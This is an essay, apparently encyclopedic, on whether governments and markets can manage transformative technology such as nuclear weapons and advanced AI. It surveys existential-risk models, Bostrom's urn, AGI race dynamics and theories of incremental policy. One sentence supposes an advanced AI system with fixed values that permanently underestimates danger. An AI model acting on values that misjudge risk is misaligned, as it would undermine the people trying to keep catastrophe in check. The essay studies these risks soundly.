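# Can human institutions cope with transformative technology in the next 25 to 50 years?

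## What the question asks and where it comes from

Since the middle of the twentieth century, scientists, historians and, more recently, AI developers have asked whether governments, laws, markets and treaties can keep pace with technologies powerful enough to remake or destroy society. Some of them expect humanity to either succeed or fail at managing the change within about 25 to 50 years. They find it less and less credible that people can get by as usual, with small corrections and no radical change in how they govern themselves.

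### Von Neumann's argument

The mathematician John von Neumann (1955) stated the worry early and unusually clearly in *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay that Fortune magazine published that June. He was then a member of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, and one of his computers had played a key part in building the hydrogen bomb. The essay looked 25 years ahead, to 1980.

Von Neumann argued that from the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, the industrial revolution had a safety factor, which was room to expand. When new machines strained the existing order, people could spread the activity over more territory and bind more of the world together politically. Industrialisation brought cheaper energy, easier control of processes and faster communication. People used these gains to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human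 reaction times and habits set the pace of most undertakings. The political, economic and cultural units that technology affected therefore grew. The size of the earth limits that growth, and von Neumann thought that technology had nearly reached the limit, leaving the world "undersized and underorganized".

He saw the effect first in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to function as military units, and he expected existing nations soon to be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. He considered nuclear weapons only the extreme case of a more general effect. He gave much of the essay to abundant nuclear energy, automation and climate control, which he expected within a few decades. A thin layer of coloured matter spread over an ice field could melt it and alter the local climate, at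 a cost comparable to building a railway system. Measures in the Arctic might then change the weather in temperate countries, and the knowledge needed to improve a climate could also be used to turn it into a weapon. Such technology ties every nation's affairs to every other's, but national bodies still make the decisions.

He considered banning the dangerous technologies a "pseudosolution". Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can stop one kind for long without stopping the other. Even military secrecy, the most determined attempt to separate them, held for perhaps half a decade. Because the harmful techniques often have military uses, a ban also rewards whoever breaks it, so someone would have to enforce it across the whole world. An authority able to do that would itself be a solution to international conflict, so the ban presupposes what it is meant to help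 achieve. He also doubted that an industrial civilisation would accept such restraint before the disasters had happened. He would have preferred an end to war, but he noted that the revulsion against war after 1914–18 had not survived its first serious crisis twenty years later.

Von Neumann's remaining answer was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". This is a stricter standard than ordinary trial and error, which tolerates wrong steps as long as somebody notices and repairs them. He had warned a few pages earlier that a minor advance in nuclear weaponry could decide a war before anyone had time to devise a countermeasure. He also wrote that humanity would have to develop new political forms and procedures, and that most early guesses about them would be wrong. So he was not simply a defender of small adjustments, since he distrusted every grand scheme on offer in 1955 but still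 expected politics to change deeply. His date of 1980 passed without nuclear war or climate control, but the problem he described persisted.

### The terms

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) tried to define the loose word "transformative" more precisely. Their account centers on practically irreversible change, which no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. Electricity qualifies, since trying to do without it now would very likely kill many people. They then sort such changes by how much of life they affect and how far they shift measures of human welfare. Nuclear weapons permanently changed warfare but had little effect on most of the economy. Electricity changed nearly everything, but did not by itself alter long-run trends in health and income as the industrial revolution did.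 Only the agricultural and industrial revolutions reach their highest level, and each seems to have come from a cluster of technologies rather than one invention.

Here, a *transformative technology* is a technology or group of technologies that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or that gives people the means to destroy it. The second criterion is included because the breadth of a technology's effects is a poor guide to its danger. It covers nuclear weapons, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place at the lowest level of their classification because the effects were narrow.

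*Institutions* are the lasting bodies and rules through which people decide and act together, such as governments, laws, courts, markets, firms, professions and treaties. This definition is broader than von Neumann's political units, and the difference matters for AI because a few companies make many of the decisions.

*Coping* means getting through the transition without an irreversible catastrophe or a lasting loss of people's control over their own affairs. A country that suffered ten years of mass unemployment and then recovered would have coped. A world whose people could no longer change who or what governed them would have failed to cope, even if it were rich and peaceful.

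The phrase *muddling through* comes from *The science of "muddling" through* (1959) by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought the practice was better than its name suggests. It means handling a problem by a series of small changes to existing arrangements, corrected as results come in, without an overall plan. *Radical social change* is a deliberate and rapid change in the basic distribution of power or in the form of government, such as binding world control of a technology. The industrial revolution doesn't meet this definition, because although it redistributed power on an enormous scale, nobody planned it and it took generations.

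### Three claims that travel together

The view in the opening paragraph contains three claims, and evidence for one of them often passes as evidence for the others.

The timing claim is that a transition will come within 25 to 50 years, which from 2026 means by some point between 2051 and 2076. It is false if, by 2076, no new technology has changed society as much as industrialization did or given people a new means of destroying it. That could happen if AI research stalls, or if AI works well but spreads so slowly that society changes no faster than it did with electricity. The transition for nuclear weapons began in 1945, so for them the claim can only mean that the danger will be resolved one way or the other within the period.

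The two-outcome claim is that a transition must end in success or failure. The version worth arguing about is that a society cannot live for long with a technology that could destroy it without either removing the danger or succumbing to it. A weaker version, that on any chosen date an irreversible catastrophe either has happened or has not, is true by definition. The disputed third outcome, in which people carry on with partial measures and a danger that never quite goes away, would refute the stronger version. The historian Michael Bess (2020) names this outcome in *Plan B for Strong AI*, where his book outline moves from chapters on global integration and collective security to a part entitled "The muddling path to 2100: makeshift solutions, fingers crossed".

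The deepest disagreement in the subject is probably over whether carrying on is a real outcome or only an early stage of one of the other two. Eight decades with nuclear weapons look like an example of carrying on. A defender of the two-outcome claim will reply that those decades could still lead to one of the two outcomes, and no number of quiet years can disprove that. The claim can be tested only if it includes a deadline or a figure for the annual risk.

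The insufficiency claim is that small adjustments will not be enough. It is false if society copes with tools that governments and firms already use, such as licences, audits, liability rules, export controls and agreements between pairs of states. The claim is hard to judge even afterwards. A society might cope only by luck, while its small measures did nothing. Or small measures might accumulate over thirty years into an international inspectorate that could shut down a laboratory anywhere, and both sides would claim to have been right. By the definitions above, that slow accumulation counts as muddling through, because radical social change has to be rapid as well as deliberate.

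None of the three claims implies another. Advanced AI could arrive in 2035 and regulators could handle it roughly as they handled aviation, which would make the timing claim true and the insufficiency claim false. The two-outcome claim could be true even if success came through a series of small steps. Rapid progress in AI, the evidence people cite most, bears directly on the timing claim, but it bears on the insufficiency claim only with a further premise about how fast institutions can act.

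### From Muehlhauser to Amodei

By 2014 some of the people asking von Neumann's question had AI in mind. Luke Muehlhauser (2014), in *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all intellectual work, and in particular AGI that improves itself through its own research. He began with a meeting of prominent people in science, technology, finance and politics, where someone proposed that countries copy one another's best practices, such as opt-out organ donation, which raises donation rates. Everyone agreed that the idea was obviously good but could never happen, and the meeting moved on. He concluded that a civilisation like this should not be playing with self-improving machines.

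The anecdote is weak evidence. No country faces ruin for keeping an opt-in register, and people who neglect a low-stakes chore may behave differently under threat. Muehlhauser himself gave counterexamples. An observer in 1950 might well have predicted all-out nuclear war within fifty years, yet humanity avoided it, "if only barely". Governments also agreed internationally to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which is close to the kind of measure von Neumann had dismissed. Muehlhauser wondered whether competence rises on its own when capability jumps, but left the question open.

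His more durable contribution was to divide the question into how difficult the problem is and how competent the civilisation that has to solve it is. He was gloomy about the difficulty, for reasons that go beyond AI. People usually get something right after dozens or hundreds of failures, but they may have only a few attempts at controlling a machine cleverer than its makers. He also expected a race in which firms and states would cut corners on safety to stay ahead. He compared this to an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which hockey players left to themselves would not wear helmets because a bareheaded player gains a slight edge, although most would have voted for a rule requiring them. Once all the players go bareheaded, nobody has an edge and they still get injured. His view of competence was a judgement, not a proof. In *Elites and AI*, a collection of other people's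 stated opinions, he asked whether the world's elites would manage the arrival of AI well and answered "probably not", but he did not present the collection as strong evidence.

In January 2026, Dario Amodei brought the question to a far larger public in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that humanity was about to receive enormous power, and that it was "deeply unclear" whether its social, political and technological systems were mature enough to wield it. He defined powerful AI as systems smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought such systems might be one or two years away, or considerably further. He described a test that humanity would either pass, leading to a flourishing society, or fail, leading to "slavery and destruction".

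Amodei accepted the timing claim with a much shorter timeline, and the two-outcome claim at least as rhetoric. He did not then accept the insufficiency claim. He wanted limited rules first, with stronger ones if evidence of imminent danger appeared, and he called stopping or substantially slowing the technology untenable. His grounds would have been familiar in 1955: the method is simple, the potential military and economic gains are vast, and nobody can enforce a halt on everyone. He ended by citing humanity's habit of finding strength at the last minute, much as von Neumann had ended by citing its apparent ability to come through crises. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *on the adolescence of technology*, compared this strategy to the luck of Inspector Clouseau. Past survival offers limited reassurance, because a species that had failed such a test would have left nobody to write about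 it.

Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and has a commercial interest in how people see AI's power and the remedies for its dangers. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, observed that the essay also worked as marketing, since the safeguards it praised set Anthropic apart from its rivals, though he did not think Amodei insincere. Kahn also checked Amodei's early 2025 forecast that AI would produce as much as 90% of all new code before the year was out. That proved largely true inside Anthropic, but the share at most other businesses was about 20% to 40%. Amodei sees the technology early and at close range, and he may overestimate how closely the rest of the world resembles his own company.

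His position then changed quickly. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He wrote that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from a toy to the kind of system he had described in January. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was calling on companies to slow the improvement of their models, an idea he had dismissed eight months before. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still judged a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" but outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI development.

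Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project that this did not go far enough. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. He wanted a pause as soon as possible, followed by a determined effort to reach an international deal. The two men agree that the danger is close and that human choices will decide the outcome. They disagree about whether the proposal goes far enough, which depends on how long it takes to make such systems safe and how long a leading country can safely wait. Nobody can yet measure either well.

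### Why no single kind of evidence settles it

Muehlhauser compared his pessimism to a guess about whether self-driving taxis or a Mars colony would come first. Such a guess draws on many rough models of incentives, spending, technical obstacles and expert opinion, and no simple argument can justify it. He thought a proper case for either optimism or pessimism would need at least a book.

Each kind of evidence also has different limits. A mathematical argument can show what follows if a danger persists at a given level every year, but it cannot establish that level or whether people will reduce it. Historical evidence can help with both, though it covers only a handful of transitions, none involving a technology that might itself make decisions. There are good measurements of how long legislatures and regulators take to act, mostly on problems that left time to correct mistakes. Experimenters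 can put officials or students under pressure for an afternoon, but they cannot run a civilisation twice. Forecasters have track records on questions that resolve within a few years, but not on catastrophes that have never happened. The present handling of AI is the most direct evidence, but it covers only a few years, during which the technology has been changing faster than anyone can study the response. Radical change is even harder to assess because governments have so rarely attempted anything like binding world control of a technology. Their refusals show a good deal about what states will accept, but very little about whether such control would work.

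## The theory that lasting risk forces success or failure

The two-outcome claim has some simple arithmetic behind it. Suppose every year carries the same probability, h, of an irreversible catastrophe if none has happened before. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h)^T. The chance of a catastrophe at some point in those T years is therefore

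1 − (1 − h)^T

An annual risk of 1% gives a 22% chance of catastrophe over 25 years and 39% over 50. An annual risk of 0.1% gives 2.5% and 4.9%. For any constant annual risk above zero, the total approaches 100% as the period gets longer, so a society that only holds the risk steady will eventually suffer the catastrophe.

The result changes if the risk falls. A risk that starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years adds up to only about 13% over all future time, and nearly all of that comes in the first 50 years.

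| Annual risk | Over 25 years | Over 50 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 22% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1%, constant | 2.5% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 1%, halving every 50 years | 19% | 30% | 51% |
| 1%, halving every 10 years | 11% | 13% | 13% |

Annual risk also has to fall fast enough. If it only halves each time the elapsed time doubles, the total risk still approaches 100%, though extremely slowly. The dispute is therefore about whether annual risk falls, how fast, and what makes it fall.

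How soon a catastrophe becomes likely depends on the annual risk. At a constant 0.1% a year, a catastrophe becomes more likely than not only after about 690 years. A 90% chance of catastrophe within 50 years would require an annual risk of about 4.5%. Someone who thinks the danger is steady and low can therefore accept the whole argument and still expect that by 2076 people will have neither ended the danger nor suffered a catastrophe. Expecting one or the other by then requires a high annual risk or some reason to think that the danger will soon end permanently.

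### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) saw invention itself as a source of danger. He compared it to drawing balls from an urn, where no ball can be put back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thought people had avoided drawing one so far through luck rather than careful policy. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He asked what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough to make one.

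His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
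- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of global output lasting over a decade. This threshold is lower than the one for irreversible catastrophe, since survivors of devastation might rebuild.

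Bostrom sorted the possible vulnerabilities by how they would lead to destruction. In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it, as with the bomb made of glass and metal. How easy an attack must be to qualify depends on how much damage a single successful one does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he thought civilisation would probably last only a few years.

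In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have ordinary reasons to use their destructive power. Bostrom's example is a world where submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect, so whichever nuclear state strikes first survives fairly well. In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each gain a little from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions warm it by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.

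Type-0 covers accidents that would happen even among well-coordinated people, because they believe the benefits of an action outweigh its harms. A physics experiment, for example, might start a reaction that converts the planet into an exotic substance called strange matter. Analysts put the chance of this at practically zero, but they can be wrong. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15 megatons because they had overlooked the contribution of one lithium isotope.

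These distinctions affect what could lower annual risk. The threat of punishment might deter a government from a first strike, but not someone who is willing to die. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because with some technologies one such person could cause a catastrophe. His general remedies are preventive policing and global governance, both far stronger than any that exist.

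Bostrom left open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis bears on the insufficiency claim more directly than the arithmetic does, because the semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present political order. But part of that connection is true by definition, since a black ball is a technology that the present order cannot survive. Anyone who grants that the urn contains one must therefore grant that drastic change is needed. The argument depends on whether such a ball exists. The thought experiments show that one is conceivable, and past near misses make the possibility less remote, but neither provides a probability or a date.

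### Protective inventions and linked draws

Bostrom's account allows for the objection that inventions also protect people. Vaccines reduce the danger from plagues, and better detection of new diseases makes an engineered pathogen easier to contain. In his view, a vulnerability begins when someone discovers a dangerous technique and ends when a later technology makes the damage practical to prevent. If no such protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

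One black ball therefore doesn't imply unending danger, since protective inventions can end the danger, but they may arrive too late. The total risk depends on how long they take and how high the risk is in the meantime. Bostrom therefore favoured "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He did not think this would help much where defence remains harder than attack however far technology advances.

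The other weakness is that the draws are not independent. If they were, and each had the same chance p of being black, the chance of at least one black ball in n draws would be 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula with inventions in place of years. Bostrom suggested picturing strings between the balls, so that pulling out one drags others along. For example, the same biological knowledge can produce both a pathogen and its vaccine. But one dangerous invention can also lead to another, so dependence does not always reduce the risk.

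Being unsure whether the urn contains a black ball is different from knowing that every draw carries a risk. Suppose the annual risk is equally likely to be 1% or zero. Then the total probability of catastrophe never exceeds 50%, however long people wait. Each year without a catastrophe is also slight evidence that the risk is zero. After 80 such years, the probability that the risk is 1% falls from 50% to about 31%, though this update deserves some suspicion, like any reassurance drawn from past survival. Even so, the proof that catastrophe is certain assumes that a risk really exists every year, so it does not apply when the risk may be zero.

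### How wealth could bring the risk down

The most developed account of why annual risk might fall comes from an economics paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024). It defines existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. The paper begins with a world in which annual risk depends only on the level of technology and is never exactly zero. In that world, if advancing technology does not eventually push the risk towards zero, a catastrophe is certain. If the risk falls towards zero fast enough, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely, and getting through the dangerous levels of technology sooner improves that chance.

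In this model, stagnation eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagined a shock that returned the world to its state in 1924. The risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again, and enough repetitions of the past century would presumably end in disaster.

This leaves open why technology should ever make the world safer, since it seems to have done the opposite so far. Their answer is a second model with a single planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. If A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, consumption is A × x and the annual risk is

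a constant × A^α × x^β

The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the risk, and β measures how strongly sacrifice lowers it. The sacrifice might be a ban on a risky production process, or money spent on detecting pandemics. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

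At first people are poor, so extra consumption is worth a lot and the future comparatively little. The planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the risk rises with technology. Eventually people are rich enough that a little more consumption hardly improves their lives, while they would lose a great deal in a catastrophe. From then on the planner diverts a growing share of resources to safety, so consumption grows more slowly and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall in risk an "existential risk Kuznets curve". It resembles the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution first grows and then shrinks as a country becomes richer.

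They simulated it with technology growing at 2% a year, γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2 and a present annual risk of about 0.1%. In this simulation, the risk peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. Jumping ahead ten years would add about 0.7 percentage points to that chance, because it skips ten years of danger.

The model does lead to success or failure, but over centuries, much longer than the 25 to 50 years in question. With the same parameters, the annual risk peaks at a little under 0.2%, and in the long run it falls by only about 0.4% of its own value each year, which halves it roughly every 170 years. By a rough calculation, only about 7 percentage points of the 35% chance of catastrophe fall within the next 50 years.

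### What breaks the result

The outcome depends heavily on γ. If γ is above 1, the value of civilisation approaches a ceiling while the benefit of extra consumption keeps shrinking, so the planner tolerates less and less risk. If γ is below 1, the benefit of extra consumption grows in step with the value of what could be lost, so the planner accepts a constant risk. If γ is exactly 1, the risk falls only in inverse proportion to elapsed time. When γ is 1 or less, the risk therefore falls too slowly or not at all, and the optimal policy makes eventual catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. Such estimates come from ordinary choices, such as how much to work, and nobody has much evidence on whether they apply to the survival of a civilisation.

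The result also fails if β is no larger than α. People then cannot lower the risk by putting all the gains from new technology into safety, and they can escape it only if consumption falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assumed that β exceeds α rather than deriving it from evidence, and this is close to assuming that the problem can be solved. Aschenbrenner had found a similar limit in the 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, where people cannot avert an eventual catastrophe if the risk grows too strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish too fast. Slow growth can also lead to catastrophe. With the simulated values of α, β and γ, people would not become rich quickly enough to avert it if technology improved only as the fourth power of time.

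Some evidence supports the idea that richer societies buy more safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the rising share of spending that goes to health and the sharp growth of research on alternative energy. But most health spending protects the person who pays for it or that person's fellow citizens. Preventing a global catastrophe protects everyone, including those who contributed nothing, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to others. The energy example is more relevant, though it concerns a danger that develops slowly enough for people to watch.

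The planner is a more serious difficulty. A planner who weighs the whole world's consumption against the whole world's safety is in effect a perfect institution, and the question is whether existing institutions can do anything similar. In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich people are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. It adds that the fall could also be prevented if an advanced AI system had its values fixed before anyone realised that rising consumption increased the danger, because the system might then permanently underestimate the risk.

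*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models developers choosing between speed and safety. It finds that existential risk depends on market structure, resource constraints and institutions as well as on technical factors.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledged this limitation. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule regardless of technology, and faster progress can reduce the chance of survival to zero. They concluded that slowing all technological progress lowers total risk only if policy fails badly and for a long time. Readers who think policy does fail in this way can accept the mathematics and conclude that technology should be slowed. In a version dated December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner still held that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may well be high.

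### Jones and the option of stopping

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should keep using an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In his basic model, the danger ends completely when people stop using the AI for economic growth. People should continue as long as a year's growth outweighs that year's risk of death, and stop once the annual risk, multiplied by the value of a year of life in units of annual consumption, equals the growth rate.

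With growth of 10% a year and a 1% annual risk, it is best to stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Suppose the ratio starts at six. If γ is 1, it rises slowly, and it is best to continue for 40 years. By then consumption has multiplied about 55 times, and the accumulated chance of having killed everyone is 33%. If γ is 2, the ratio rises much faster, and it is best to stop after four and a half years, with an accumulated risk of about 4%. The best stopping time is therefore very sensitive to γ, whose value is uncertain.

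Jones remains cautious even if AI would bring vast wealth, because when γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. *AI acceleration* notes that the main exception is AI that lengthens people's lives. People would then be risking their lives to gain more life, so a much larger gamble can be worthwhile.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a γ above 1 gives civilisation its chance of survival, because growth pays for safety, while in Jones's model it makes society halt growth early. The models differ mostly in where the danger comes from. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call it *state risk* if people face it for as long as they live with a technology, as with a stockpile of weapons, and *transition risk* if it comes from developing something new, as with a draw from Bostrom's urn. Stopping development doesn't protect people from state risk, but it is the safest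 course if all the risk is transition risk. Faster development may leave transition risk unchanged, since people run the same experiments sooner, but it raises the risk if running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in turn.

AI plausibly involves both kinds of risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models one risk for every month spent at a given level of capability and another for every unit of capability gained. Slower development adds state risk because it means more months at each level, but it also gives safety research time to reduce both kinds. The paper's reference scenario has a 75% probability of catastrophe, half of it from state risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same probability for development without any pacing. In its model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of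 what it would have been. If that year came before any of the danger, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 39%.

A single year would matter enormously if those numbers were right. But the 75% is an assumption, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* sets the productivity of safety research to match a judgement about risk, not a measured rate. The calculation shows how valuable a delay could be if people used it to learn, but not how much they would learn.

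### A time of perils

Philosophers named the idea of a temporary danger before economists modelled it. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner credited Derek Parfit, Carl Sagan and Toby Ord with the claim that humanity is living through a once-in-history "time of perils", in which it will either secure stability or perish. Ord holds that technology has given people the power to destroy themselves before they have learned to handle it safely. He thinks that if they get through this period, they can lower the risk and keep it low. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

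The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argued that this picture needs a much larger fall in risk than its defenders have justified. He also argued that the belief that existential risk is very high, for which he used a round figure of 20% a century, is in tension with the belief that reducing it has astronomical value, though the two seem to support each other.

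The more dangerous later centuries are, the less people gain by surviving this one. If the risk stays at 20% a century, humanity will survive four more full centuries on average. Eliminating this century's risk would add only one more, because the risk would return to 20% in the next. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds about 5 years to humanity's expected future if later centuries carry a 20% risk, and about 100 years if they carry a 1% risk.

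Anyone who holds both beliefs must therefore expect the risk to fall soon and by a large amount. An expected future of a million years requires a risk of about one in ten thousand per century, 2,000 times lower than 20%. Thorstad thought the assumption that risk would fall this low was empirically questionable. One reader, replying to *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* on the Effective Altruism Forum, conceded that if risk stayed constant after the perilous period, the case for focusing on the far future would be much weaker, though still fairly strong.

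Thorstad's objection is strong against claims about millions of years but has less force over shorter periods. If the risk is 20% this century and 5% in each later century, humanity has about an even chance of lasting 1,000 years. That requires a fourfold fall in risk, which is not extraordinary. But this outcome also fits poorly with the two-outcome claim, because people would spend those thousand years neither secure nor destroyed. If Thorstad is right that a collapse in risk is implausible, it is harder to count lasting safety as one of the two likely outcomes.

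Trammell and Aschenbrenner agreed with Thorstad that writers had mostly asserted the time of perils without a strong defence. They offered their planner's growing willingness to pay for safety as the missing explanation. Thorstad had criticised the model in an earlier draft, and they believe the current version withstands his criticism. In their simulation, the risk can fall gradually. At the long-run rate of 0.4% a year, it would fall about 55-fold over a thousand years, provided that growth continues and policy remains optimal throughout.

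## The theory that step-by-step adjustment is enough

In his 1959 article on muddling through, Lindblom argued that no official ever knows what everybody values and what every policy will do, even with a problem as ordinary as inflation. He thought societies could still reach good policies through small corrections made by people who disagree with one another. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model does have this knowledge, but if Lindblom was right, the lack of such a planner for the whole world matters less than the economic models imply.

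### Root and branch

Lindblom imagined an administrator responsible for inflation policy. The administrator could start by ranking every value at stake, including full employment, reasonable business profits, the protection of small savings and the prevention of a stock market crash. The administrator would then work out how much of one value is worth giving up for another, list every possible policy, from strict central control without market prices to a market without public controls, and compare them all. Lindblom called this the "root" method. It requires a vast inquiry into what people value and then a vast calculation, and no government has the time or capacity for either.

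In practice, the administrator takes stable prices as the main goal, allows for one or two complications such as employment, and ignores most other values. He compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, chooses one, watches what happens and starts again. Lindblom called this the "branch" method, or successive limited comparisons. The University of Utah's teaching notes on *"Muddling Through"* contrast it with the "root" method, in which people settle their goals before looking for the means. Under the branch method they do both at once, since someone may discover how much he cares about employment only when he has to choose between two budgets. The root method also requires planners to show that a policy is the best means to an agreed end, while the branch method only requires people to agree on the policy, even if they have opposite reasons. An employer might support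 state pensions to avoid paying for private ones, while a socialist supports them on principle.

The branch method deliberately leaves out important consequences and alternatives. Pal's *Assessing incrementalism* summarises Lindblom's defence that every important value or interest has a watchdog. For example, if a finance ministry forgets small savers, pensioners' groups complain, legislators take up the complaint and the ministry changes its policy. Others then respond to the change. Lindblom called this partisan mutual adjustment, and thought it could often consider more of a society's values than any attempt at a complete analysis.

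This defence fails where an interest has no watchdog. People who have not been born cannot lobby, and neither can people who don't know that something is harming them. Mutual adjustment also takes time, because each party has to see what the others have done before responding.

Later research supports Lindblom's criticism of planning better than it supports his alternative. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor, in *A Model of Muddling Through*, called the arguments about whether the method works "frustratingly inconclusive". In *Incrementalism dead yet flourishing* (2015), he found that evidence had grown stronger since 1959 for two of Lindblom's premises, that individual minds are limited and that conflicting preferences shape policy. He also found that the branch method had almost disappeared as a complete strategy, though its separate rules of thumb were thriving in many applied fields,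 often combined with the root method's optimisation. Proof that nobody can plan for a transformative technology would not show that small steps are enough, because both methods might fail.

### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied similar reasoning to physical danger. He began with two ways of managing risk, "trial and error, and trial without error". Trial without error means refusing to try something until someone shows it is safe. It belongs to a strategy he called anticipation, in which a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them before they do damage. The alternative is resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers after they appear and to recover from them. A ban on certain medicines is anticipation, while a drug industry that can quickly invent new treatments is a form of resilience.

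Wildavsky thought resilience was usually better, partly because anticipation depends on predicting the right danger. If a society spends money preventing a disaster that never comes, it can't use that money to deal with another. A drug industry, by contrast, is useful against diseases nobody has predicted. He also worried that a society that tries fewer new things makes fewer mistakes to learn from, and that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it somewhere else.

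Wildavsky defended this view in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He denied that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He wrote that accidents showed that risk was part of life, and that the recent fear of risk in almost every field probably had more to do with people than with the world around them. However, Three Mile Island was an easy case for him, because the accident melted part of a reactor core but caused no immediate deaths, and engineers could study what had gone wrong.

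Wildavsky accepted that resilience is sometimes not enough. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) described a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. In that situation, they wrote, people would need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". Wildavsky also accepted in *Searching for Safety* that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. An advocate of resilience can therefore agree with Bostrom that a true black ball calls for prevention, and still doubt that many technologies resemble one.

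### When trial and error works

A government that takes a step, waits for the result and then adjusts will leave people better off only if they survive its mistakes in good enough shape to try again. Small steps do not guarantee this. Ten steps that each carry a 1% chance of ruin carry a combined chance of 9.6%, barely less than a single leap with a 10% chance. Dividing the leap into steps makes people safer mainly if they learn something along the way that lets them stop or change course.

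People can learn from an error only if they notice it. A chemical that causes cancer after 20 years may have reached every household before doctors diagnose the first case. Taking small steps helps little in such a case, because each step still looks successful when people decide on the next.

They must also be able to trace the damage to its cause. If a city changes one traffic rule and accidents rise, officials have some idea of what to reverse. If it changes ten rules in the year that driverless taxis arrive, they may not know what caused the increase. Rapid technological change makes causes harder to trace because more things change at once.

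Finally, people have to correct the error before it compounds. A mistake compounds when the damage spreads by itself, as an infection does, or when people come to depend on its cause. Firms invest in the new arrangement, workers forget how to manage without it, and those who profit from it gain the means to defend it. Correction may still be possible, but it gets harder every year. The Utah notes recommend designing a policy so that officials measure its results at set points and keep future options open, which makes errors easier to see and reverse.

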